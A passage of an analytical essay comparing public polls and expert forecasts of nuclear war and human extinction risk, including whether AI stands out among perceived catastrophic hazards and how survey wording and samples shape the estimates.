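Gallup found more optimism in the 1990s. In 1991, 28% of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and in 1998, 37% did. The General Social Survey used a finer scale in a set of questions about military events in the next ten years, including one (*lessnuke*) about an arms agreement with the Russians. Respondents rated each event from 1 (won't happen) to 7 (certain), although a 4 isn't necessarily a probability of 50%.

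More recent polls cover different periods. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Say Nuclear War Likely This Century* asked likely voters in 2017 about the years to 2100, and Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* (2024) asked about only the next three years. YouGov used the ten-year period in a poll of 1,148 Americans in the autumn of 2025, as it had in February 2022. The last column of the table leaves out people who said they didn't know, because they made up 26% of YouGov's sample in 2022 but hardly any of Gallup's.

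| Poll | Period | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1991 | 10 years | 28% | 69% | 29% |
| Gallup, 1998 | 10 years | 37% | 61% | 38% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2017 | To 2100 | 57% | 32% | 64% |
| YouGov, February 2022 | 10 years | 34% | 40% | 46% |
| Verasight, October 2024 | 3 years | 32% | 50% | 39% |
| YouGov, autumn 2025 | 10 years | 46% | 37% | 55% |

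People's answers depend surprisingly little on the length of the period. An annual risk of about 0.8% from 2017 onward would be enough to make a nuclear war more likely than not by 2100, and that is close to what Tetlock's experts estimated for any use of nuclear weapons in combat. The annual risk would have to be 6.7% to make a war more likely than not within ten years, and more than 20% within three years. Far fewer people should therefore call a war likely within three years than within eighty, yet about a third still did. As with pandemics, many people may be answering a vaguer question about whether a war is coming.

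Politics also affects the answers. In the autumn of 2025, with Donald Trump as president, 57% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov that a nuclear war was likely within ten years. In February 2024, under Joe Biden, YouGov reported that a third of Republicans but only 16% of Democrats thought another world war was very likely within five to ten years. The questions were different, but supporters of the party out of power were more worried both times. The true risk may depend on who is president, but that alone can't explain why the two parties switched places.

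### The reported jump to 67%

Williams and colleagues report that the share of US adults who considered a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The 67% figure is probably a mistake. It comes from *How likely do you think we are to get into a nuclear war* (2024), a page on Statista, which republishes other organisations' data. Statista credits YouGov and gives the same question wording as in 2022.

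YouGov polled 1,000 Americans between 1 and 7 February 2024, which matches the dates and sample size Williams and colleagues give for the 67%. But YouGov's article on that poll reports a similar figure, 68%, as the share who thought a future world war would probably involve nuclear weapons. Somebody who thinks a world war very unlikely could still agree with that. YouGov asked the conditional question again in April 2025, and the answers look much more like the disputed ones than the 2022 answers do.

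| | Very likely | Fairly likely | Fairly unlikely | Very unlikely | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war within ten years, February 2022 | 11% | 23% | 23% | 17% | 26% |
| Disputed figures, February 2024 | 29% | 38% | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| Nuclear weapons used if a world war breaks out, April 2025 | 34% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Statista's summary of the 2024 results also gives 17% for "very unlikely", which is the 2022 figure and would make the five answers add up to 113%. Statista seems to have updated the numbers on an old page without changing all of the text, and may have left the old question in place too.

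The 67% would be odd even without these clues, because the share of people who expect a nuclear war can't sensibly be larger than the share who expect a major war. Only 61% of respondents in YouGov's February 2024 poll expected a world war within five to ten years. In a larger YouGov poll of 36,421 adults that July, about 62% thought a major war of any kind was likely within ten years, if the published shares run in the usual order from "very likely" down. YouGov also asked Britons the conditional question in early 2024, and 59% thought the use of nuclear weapons likely, according to The Jerusalem Post.

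The rise from 34% in 2022 to 46% in 2025 is therefore a better guide than the supposed doubling. Part of that rise comes from fewer people saying they didn't know. The share who were worried about personally experiencing a nuclear war fell from 69% to 65%.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Many people have expected a nuclear war for decades, and it hasn't happened. Whether this shows that the public overestimates the risk depends on how high the estimates were. The table shows the chance of getting through forty or eighty years without a nuclear war if the yearly risk stays the same.

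| Yearly risk | No war in 40 years | No war in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% | 20% |
| 6.7% (an even chance every ten years) | 6% | 0.4% |

Forty years without a nuclear war are only about 1.8 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.5% as they are if it is 2%. Someone who first thought the two risks equally probable should end up about 65% confident in the lower one. Eighty years would raise the ratio only to 3.4. The record therefore can't show that the people of Pittsburgh and Chicago were wrong in 1983, and it is even weaker evidence against the 10% that Williams and colleagues collected. Even if 10% by 2045 is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't happen and the forecast will look too gloomy.

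The record is much stronger evidence against the belief that, at any given time, a nuclear war is more likely than not within the next ten years. Forty years without nuclear war favour an annual risk of 0.5% over that belief by 13 to 1, and eighty years by about 170 to 1. But people who say "likely" in 2025 may be thinking of current conflicts, and the absence of nuclear war in the 1990s doesn't refute them. The risk varies from year to year. The median expert in the 2024 study thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

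The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can look back on it. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, then everyone able to look back would see a history without one, whether the risk had been 0.5% a year or 2%. The likelihood ratio would be 1 to 1, so the decades without nuclear war would not be evidence for either figure over the other.

But most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the correction is usually smaller. Suppose a war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and that we are a random pick from everyone who might be alive after forty years. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. At a risk of 2% a year, about 45 of 100 possible histories have no war and a full population. The other 55 each have three-eighths of the population, which adds up to about 21 full populations. A person picked at random from all these histories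 would have a 68% chance of being in one without a war, compared with 92% if the risk were 0.5% a year. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 1.8 to about 1.4. For a war that kills 10 million people, or about 0.1% of humanity, it stays at about 1.8.

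## Did people already expect human extinction before AI became a public concern?

Many people gave human extinction a high probability long before AI was in the news. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in January and February 2013 for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They found that 24% put the chance of humans being "wiped out" in the next 100 years at 50% or more.

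Survey answers from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, can serve as a historical control. If people already gave high estimates of extinction risk then, we don't need AI to explain their high estimates now. The control is imperfect because some respondents may have had in mind films about murderous machines, which are decades older than ChatGPT. But AI wasn't on Randle and Eckersley's list of 23 global concerns, where the nearest items were online warfare and technological changes such as social networking.

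### Three early surveys

Randle and Eckersley also asked how likely "our existing way of life" was to end within 100 years, and 54% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more. The average estimate was 47% for the end of our way of life and 25% for the end of humanity, so people did distinguish between the two. But "our existing way of life" is vague. The way of life of 1913 had arguably ended by 2013, and by that standard 47% is too low, if anything.

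Americans were the most likely to put the chance of humanity being wiped out at 50% or more (30% did), and Britons were the least likely (19%). The share was 28% among the youngest adults and 14% among the oldest, while education made no significant difference.

In the survey, 24% of people saw at least an even chance of human extinction this century, but that figure alone overstates how frightened the public was. Most people thought extinction unlikely, with 61% putting the chance of humanity being wiped out at 20% or less.

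Tonn (2009), in *Beliefs about human extinction*, reports that 45% of almost 600 respondents to a 2004 web survey believed humans would become extinct, but many of them thought it would take 500 to 1,000 years, and others 5,000 or more. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, cite this survey and another that Tonn worked on, and say that a slight majority in both didn't expect extinction. The 45% is hard to call an overestimate because the question set no deadline. Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, so the majority's view is arguably less plausible.

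In July 2018, 395 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, typed their own percentages for three periods.

| Period | Median | Mean | Answered 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 30% |

Unlike the answers in the nuclear war polls, these depended a lot on the length of the period. Each participant saw all three periods, which probably encouraged them to keep their answers consistent. Even so, a person who gave all three median answers would be assigning a 1% chance of extinction to the next 50 years, about 4% to the 50 years after that, and only about 2% to each later half-century. It is more likely that people were picking round numbers than that they thought the late 21st century would be especially dangerous.

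The participants were fairly confident in their estimates. Their median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 on a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"), although 49 of them volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. One explanation is that people used 1% or 5% to mean "very unlikely" and were confident in that judgment rather than in the exact number.

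A median of 5% over a century is not far from specialists' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Both figures include the risk from AI, so the right benchmark for people who weren't thinking about AI would be lower.

### Why the results differ so much

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.1% of participants in an earlier study, apparently Tonn's, expected extinction within 100 years. This is compatible with the 2018 median, because a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century but thinks it will probably happen by the year 3000 would naturally answer Tonn's question with a date about a thousand years away.

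The share of people who named an extinction date within 100 years is much harder to reconcile with the 24% in Randle and Eckersley's survey who saw at least an even chance of extinction in that time. Anyone who sees such a chance should also name a date within 100 years, so the two shares should be about the same.

| Survey | People | How they answered | Extinction at least 50% likely within 100 years |
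|---|---|---|---|
| Tonn, 2004 | Almost 600 | Yes or no, then a date | About 3% (gave a date within 100 years) |
| Mechanical Turk, 2018 | 395 | Typed a percentage | 13% |
| Randle and Eckersley, 2013 | 2,073 | Chose from 11 labelled steps | 24% |

The labels in the 2013 survey probably account for some of the gap. The lowest step was "no chance, almost no chance" (1 in 100), followed by "very slight possibility" (1 in 10) and "some possibility" (3 in 10). Someone who wanted to say that extinction was possible but very unlikely therefore ended up with an estimate of 10%. That would raise the average, but it wouldn't explain answers of 50%. The labels could explain those only if people read "fairly good possibility" and ignored the "5 in 10" printed under it, which some may have done.

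The samples also differed. More than half of the 2018 participants had a university degree, and people who do online tasks for a living may be more used to percentages than the average person. But nationality makes the difference in results harder to explain, because the 2018 participants were all American and Americans were the most pessimistic group in 2013. Asking whether humans would be "wiped out" or go "extinct" doesn't seem to matter. Each wording appeared in half of the 2018 questions, and the answers weren't significantly different.

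The median can be unstable even when the wording stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk about human extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same question wording and had more than 200 participants each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. Participants chose from a list that included six options below 1%, so people who all thought extinction very unlikely could give answers thousands of times apart. The means stayed between 11% and 18% across the surveys because they depended mainly on the minority who chose large numbers.

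### Before and after ChatGPT

Coleman and colleagues asked Americans in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and again in March 2024 to estimate the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. The median estimate was 5% both times. The mean fell from 20.1% to 15.4%, a barely statistically significant drop.

If people had added AI to their existing list of dangers, the total should have gone up. The samples were small (185 and 251 people) and would have missed a modest rise. The first survey also took place during a pandemic and the first months of the war in Ukraine, so growing fear of AI might have offset fading fear of something else. Still, these two surveys give no reason to think that AI made people expect extinction more than they already did.

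A third American sample, from March 2023, complicates this a little. The median among people who had received no training was 12%. AI was getting a great deal of attention at the time, but the question had also changed. It now listed possible causes of extinction, including nuclear war, an asteroid, an engineered pandemic and advanced AI, whereas the 2024 question listed none. The list may have reminded people of dangers they would otherwise have forgotten. In China, where Coleman and colleagues had expected more optimism, 143 people gave a median of 15% in February 2023, although the difference from the US in 2022 wasn't statistically significant.

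Other participants in March 2023 first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning about expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. One example was a volcano that would probably not erupt but was still worth preparing for. Their median estimate of extinction was 5%, less than half that of the untrained group. Perhaps some untrained people gave a high number to express how terrible extinction would be, and the training taught participants to separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. In any case, people can't have held their estimates very firmly if a short lesson about risk made this much difference.

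The estimates also have little to do with what people want done. In the 2024 survey, participants ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight priorities for society, behind healthcare and law and order but ahead of transport and car crashes. The median respondent in the 2022 survey said that preventing extinction should come first only if the chance of extinction this century were at least 30%.

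The mismatch is starker for people who expect the end very soon. In an Ipsos poll of May 2012, one in seven people around the world said that the end of the world was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out, or taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. That is decent evidence against a sincere belief that the world will end in December. It is much weaker evidence against a sincere belief in a 5% chance over a century, because a person who holds that belief should still pay the mortgage. (Randle and Eckersley began their survey within weeks of the supposed apocalypse, which may have affected the answers in either direction.)

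### Do the same people expect every disaster?

The high numbers from before 2022 fit the general-inflation hypothesis, but to establish it, we would need to know whether the people who give high estimates for one catastrophe also give them for the others.

Randle and Eckersley's survey provides some indirect evidence. They asked people how worried they were about global issues, such as terrorism and water shortages, and personal ones, such as loneliness, retirement and finding a job. They also asked how stressed people had felt in the past month. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with people's estimates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

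| | Way of life ends | Humans wiped out |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about global issues | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Concern about personal issues | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Stress in the past month | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Worry about loneliness and retirement predicted people's estimates of extinction almost as well as worry about the state of the world did, even though those concerns should have no bearing on whether humanity survives. It predicted estimates of the milder outcome less well, which suggests that mood influenced the answers about extinction more. Randle and Eckersley doubted that the answers were considered assessments of particular risks, and interpreted them as expressing a more general fear about the future.

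But the correlations are weak. Together, the two kinds of concern account for only about 8% of the variation in the estimates of extinction. The influence may also run the other way, since believing that humanity is doomed could cause stress.

Of those who gave extinction a 50% chance or more, 58% agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29% of everyone else. These pessimists were not just agreeing with everything, because they were no more likely than everyone else to agree that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future (77% and 78%).

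Some high estimates of extinction risk may come from a belief that the world is about to end. Matthew Billet and three other psychologists studied this belief in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. It measures five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a god will cause it, how much personal control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

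Nearly one in three participants believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. That isn't the same as expecting extinction, since Evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end as a step towards something better. Nonreligious participants thought the end was less imminent than the religious groups did, but in Tonn's survey, secular people were more likely than Protestants to believe that humans would die out. The people who expect "the end of the world" evidently can differ from those who expect extinction.

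Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal (such as pandemics) or technological (such as unregulated AI). Those who thought the world would end soon, or that humans would end it, generally considered their assigned risk more severe. This association held when Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. People who expected a god to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law, to prevent a disaster.

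This looks like a general tendency to see danger, but no participant rated more than one kind of risk, so the study doesn't show how strongly one person's ratings of different risks are correlated. The correlation could be very weak. If believing the end is near correlated at 0.3 with ratings of pandemics and at 0.3 with ratings of AI, and nothing else linked the two ratings, they would correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

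The most direct evidence is still that forecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for others. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this correlation high but gives no figure. It adds that the forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates for every source of risk. But pessimism about AI was partly separate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A general habit of giving high numbers should have raised their short-range forecasts too, unless they held back for fear of being proved wrong.

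The public's estimates may not be correlated in the same way. Members of the public spend minutes on these questions rather than months, so they might rely more on a general feeling of dread, or their answers might just be more random. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project begun in 2025 with US National Science Foundation funding, calls the existing literature "scanty" and plans nationally representative surveys on extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it.

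### A fragile world

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that people were answering carelessly. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of a large nuclear war this century and a 50% chance of a severe pandemic. One thinks civilisation is robust and gives either disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction. The other thinks it is brittle and puts the chance at 1 in 50. The first person's estimates of extinction are 0.02% from nuclear war and 0.05% from a pandemic, while the second person's are 0.4% and 1%. Both of the second person's estimates are twenty times higher because of a single belief about how brittle civilisation is, which might well be true.

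Some of the pessimism in Tonn's results may come from careful thought. People who thought about the future more often, and found it easier to imagine, were more likely to expect extinction. So were people who felt that humans have little control over their future, but that feeling could reflect either careful thought or a gloomy temperament.

Survey answers could distinguish the two explanations. Somebody who believes the world is fragile raises all their estimates by a similar factor, so they still rate the pandemic in the example 2.5 times as dangerous as the war, while somebody who answers out of habit, like Ann, gives both about the same number. A survey could also ask separately how likely each disaster is and how likely humanity would be to survive it. People who think civilisation is fragile should be gloomier only about survival, since fragility doesn't make an asteroid more likely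 to hit the Earth.

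## Does AI stand out when the same survey asks about several catastrophes?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about several threats to humanity. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, so AI didn't stand out to the public. But among specialists, the median for AI was about five times the median for nuclear weapons.

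The institute ran the survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, took no part in the discussions. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results for the institute, they answered some of the tournament's questions and gave no reasons.

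A survey like this is much better for comparing hazards than separate polls, because it uses the same definitions and deadlines for every hazard. In the question about AI, merely losing power to machines didn't count as extinction. The table shows the medians. The specialists' figures for AI are those Hadshar gives in a companion article.

| Extinction by 2100 | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
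|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear experts) |
| Any cause | 5% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The public's figure for AI was about five times the superforecasters' and two-thirds of the AI experts'. Its figure for nuclear weapons was 27 times the superforecasters' and nearly four times the nuclear experts'. So whichever specialists we use as the benchmark, the public overstated nuclear extinction by more than it overstated AI extinction, if it overstated AI extinction at all. As with Ann, who gave every hazard the same number, the smaller error doesn't show a better grasp of AI. (People from the same sample gave far lower figures when the institute asked for answers in the form "1 in X", so the comparisons between hazards are probably safer than the levels.)

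When each hazard is compared with the total, the public's estimate is unusual for nuclear weapons, not for AI. The public's median for AI is 40% of its median for all causes, close to the superforecasters' 38% and the experts' 50%. For nuclear weapons, the public's share is also 40%, but the superforecasters' is 7% and the experts' is 9%. These shares are rough, because the medians for individual hazards don't have to add up to the median for all causes.

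### What equal medians can hide

Two hazards can have the same median even if hardly anyone gave them the same number. Suppose three people give AI 0.2%, 2% and 20%, and give nuclear weapons 20%, 2% and 0.2%. Both medians are 2%, yet two of the three people see a hundredfold difference between the hazards. The institute lists only 478 graduates for the nuclear extinction question, about half the sample, so the AI median may come partly from different people. The public as a whole didn't rank AI above nuclear weapons, but we can't tell from the medians how many people were like Ann.

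Experts judging hazards outside their own field gave medians of 2% for AI and 0.19% for nuclear weapons. That gap is even bigger than the one between AI experts' figure for AI and nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to AI experts being gloomier.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, pooled all the tournament's forecasters except those who answered exactly zero. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was 0.0129% from AI and 0.00128% from nuclear weapons. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, that comes to about 1% and 0.1%.

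The most optimistic forecasters were an exception. At the 5th percentile, the forecast risk from nuclear weapons was about seven times the risk from AI. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that superhuman machines will ever exist can dismiss the risk from AI almost entirely, but nuclear weapons already exist. The AI forecasts were also much more spread out, with a 95th percentile about 489,000 times the 5th, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear weapons.

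AI and nuclear weapons aren't the best pair of hazards for testing the general-inflation hypothesis, because the superforecasters' medians for them differ by a factor of only five. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and considers both very unlikely might well give 1% or 2% to each. Hadshar's table has much bigger contrasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0043% for natural hazards other than disease, and 0.0018% for natural pathogens, which is about 200 times lower than their median for AI. A public median of 2% for natural pathogens as well would have been strong evidence of general inflation, and a median of 0.01% would have been strong evidence against it.

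Williams explains that the institute kept extinction by disease out of the main tournament because the written arguments might have contained dangerous information. It asked the forecasters about disease in separate surveys instead. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.012% for natural and engineered pathogens together. The seven biorisk experts who answered gave 1.01%, more than 80 times as much. Williams gives no figure for the public.

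### Dangers now and dangers later

The graduates did distinguish between AI and nuclear weapons when the deadline was close.

| Extinction from | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (public) | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons (public) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
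| Nuclear weapons (nuclear experts) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The public considered nuclear weapons a thousand times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. Superforecasters considered them only ten times as likely. The public's answers make sense for 2022, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine and ChatGPT hadn't come out yet. They are hard to explain if people give the same high number, such as 1%, to anything frightening, because they would have given it to AI as well.

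The thousandfold difference probably exaggerates how differently people felt about the two hazards. If 51 out of 100 people answer 0.001% and the other 49 answer 1%, the median is 0.001%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 1%, the median rises a thousandfold. The medians in Greenberg's 2017 surveys made similar jumps, even when the question didn't change.

The public's nuclear figures also rise too little over time. If a 1% risk by 2030 continued at the same yearly rate, it would reach about 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. The graduates' median was still 1% for 2050 and only 2% for 2100. Either they expected the danger to fade after 2030, or 1% was the number they used for something very unlikely.

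Some of the graduates' other answers contradict each other. Williams reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at that rate 9 billion more people would be born by the early 2090s, four centuries before 2500. Even with a very low birth rate of 1.2 children per woman, a model Williams cites produces at least 10 billion births before 2200.

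The extinction dates indicate whether each group thought this century was unusually dangerous. The public's median date was 2500. If there is an even chance of extinction by then and the yearly risk is constant, the chance by 2100 is about 11%. The public's median estimate for 2100 was 5%, so it treated this century as safer than later ones. Superforecasters and experts treated this century as more dangerous. The superforecasters' median date of 15,000 implies a risk of about 0.4% by 2100, but they gave 1%. The experts' date of 6261 implies about 1.3%, but they gave 6%.

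If the graduates had been especially afraid of AI or any other new technology, they would probably have rated this century as more dangerous than average, as the specialists did. Their answers seem to reflect a vague sense that humanity won't last. But people who name a date may be picturing one particular disaster rather than the date by which extinction becomes more likely than not.

The graduates were, however, more optimistic than superforecasters about autocracy. According to Williams, about 71% of the world's population lived under autocratic governments in 2022. The graduates expected this to fall to 60% by 2100, while superforecasters expected 65.5%.

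### From one bomb to extinction

The graduates largely agreed with the nuclear experts about how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon, but disagreed about how bad the consequences could be. Both groups' median estimate was a 2% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. The table gives the medians for 2030.

| By 2030, nuclear weapons will | Public | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Public compared with superforecasters |
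|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill more than 1,000 people in a single event | 7% | 4% | 4.5% | 1.8 times |
| Kill more than 10% of humanity | 4% | 0.5% | 1% | 8 times |
| Cause extinction | 1% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1,000 times |

Only four nuclear experts answered about the single event, so that column is unreliable. But the public's answers are odd even without comparing them to anyone else's. Dividing the medians gives a rough idea of how likely people thought a nuclear attack was to escalate. By this measure, the public thought more than half of the attacks that kill 1,000 people would lead to around 800 million deaths, and a quarter of those catastrophes would kill practically everyone. For superforecasters, the figures are one in eight and one in 500.

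In their written arguments, the forecasters explained why they saw such a big difference between an attack and a catastrophe. Killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some forecasters ruled out terrorists as a cause because terrorists couldn't get hundreds of weapons. Extinction would be harder still, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody is likely to target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Forecasters disagreed a lot about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

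The public's high estimate of nuclear extinction by 2100 comes mostly from the chance it gave that a catastrophe would kill everyone. It put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 10%, against 4% for superforecasters and 8% for nuclear experts, so that estimate was too high by a factor of at most 2.5. But the public thought extinction was a fifth as likely as catastrophe, while superforecasters thought it was about 1/54 as likely, a difference of a factor of about 11. Together, the factors of 2.5 and 11 make the public's extinction estimate about 27 times the superforecasters'.

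For AI, the specialists' forecasts look much more like the public's forecasts for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction at 0.38%, which is more than a sixth as high. AI experts gave 12% and 3%, so extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe. An AI that had killed a tenth of humanity might still be able to kill the rest, whereas a nuclear war would eventually end and leave the survivors to cope with the aftermath.

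Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) but below AI as a cause of extinction. A person who assumes that any nuclear war would end humanity has no reason to reverse the ranking when asked about extinction. That assumption could explain why the public's medians for extinction were equal, even if people don't generally give the same number to every hazard. People have heard for decades that a nuclear war would be the end of the world, and many may have taken it literally.

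### Do experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest risk?

Mandel (2023), a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, uses the same survey in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* to argue that experts and the public "converge in their assessment that AI poses the greatest risk". He compares the public's 2% estimate for extinction by AI with estimates of 3% from AI experts and 2% from other experts.

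The public gave AI and nuclear weapons the same figure, 2%, so the survey shows AI at best tied for the greatest risk. Mandel gives the specialists' figures for nuclear weapons but omits the public's. The graduates' figure for AI was close to the experts', but they might have given 2% to anything that could conceivably end the world. Their figure was also about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so how close the public is to specialists depends on which specialists are compared.

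Mandel also contrasts AI with nuclear power, which the public has long feared more than experts do. He thinks AI is different because the public and the experts agree about it. The same survey shows the older gap for nuclear extinction, which the public rates as nearly four times as likely as the nuclear experts do. The public's estimate is the same for AI and nuclear extinction, so only the experts' estimates differ between the two hazards.

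Mandel's evidence about specialists is better. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than nuclear weapons. Hadshar adds that both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce different risks. But the superforecasters disagree with Mandel's ranking for catastrophe, since they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

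Mandel also cites Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. In July 2023 its users gave a 41% chance that the next global catastrophe, if there was one, would come from AI. The figures were 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology and 5% for climate change. They add up to more than 100% because they come from separate questions with different forecasters. The AI figure was between 20% and 30% until September 2022 and between 30% and 50% after that, while the nuclear figure changed much less.

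This is decent evidence that forecasting enthusiasts became more worried about AI around the time ChatGPT came out. It is weak evidence about the public, because people who make forecasts on Metaculus in their free time aren't typical. The graduates answered before ChatGPT came out, so Mandel's data can't show whether the public has since come to see AI as a greater threat than nuclear weapons.

Mandel admits that the basis for the agreement is unclear, and that experts and the public might both be overestimating the risk. This conclusion is fair and fits the public's figures better than his claim about the ranking does.

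### How much to trust the specialists

The superforecasters' figures for AI may be too low to serve as a benchmark. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters did especially badly on AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts.

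Misjudging the speed of AI progress can affect a forecast of extinction, though it doesn't necessarily make that forecast wrong. After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labour across the board would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The comparison is approximate because the follow-up question counted extinction from any cause. The public's estimate of 2% for AI is only twice the superforecasters' 1%.

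A higher benchmark for AI would make the public's estimate of AI risk look more accurate, but it would also make the public look worse at comparing hazards. If the superforecasters' true figure for AI were 1%, it would be about 13 times their figure for nuclear weapons instead of five times, so the public would have missed an even bigger difference.

Other subgroups gave lower estimates. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. If that is right, the public's figure is 23 times too high. The five AI experts who did best on the same test had a median of 0.24%. But as in the 2024 nuclear study, doing well on this test is weak evidence of being right.

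The questions with known answers don't show whom to believe. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and forecasters who did well on short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much during the four months of discussion, so the graduates might have kept their own estimates even if they had taken part.

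The graduates were much less accurate than either group. Their typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, which would put them around the 3rd percentile. Among the graduates, unlike the forecasters, those who did better on the short-range questions also tended to give lower estimates for every extinction risk. The general-inflation hypothesis predicts this pattern if inflating every risk is a sign of poor judgment. Another possible explanation is that some people rushed through the survey. Someone typing random numbers would do badly on the short-range questions and give far too high a probability of extinction from every cause.

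### A median of 15% for AI alone

In a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024), the median American respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 15%. That is more than seven times the graduates' median of 2% for the same hazard and deadline. This gap between surveys is larger than the fivefold gap between the specialists' medians for AI and nuclear weapons.

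The median doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. The most common answer in the 2023 survey was about 1%, close to the graduates' median, but the mean was 26%.

There are several possible reasons for the difference between 2% and 15%. Everyone in the first survey had a degree, and many weren't American. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and AI was constantly in the news by 2023. Rethink Priorities was also studying support for a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If people read the statement before they answered, it may have made extinction seem more plausible. The surveys can't show how much each reason mattered.

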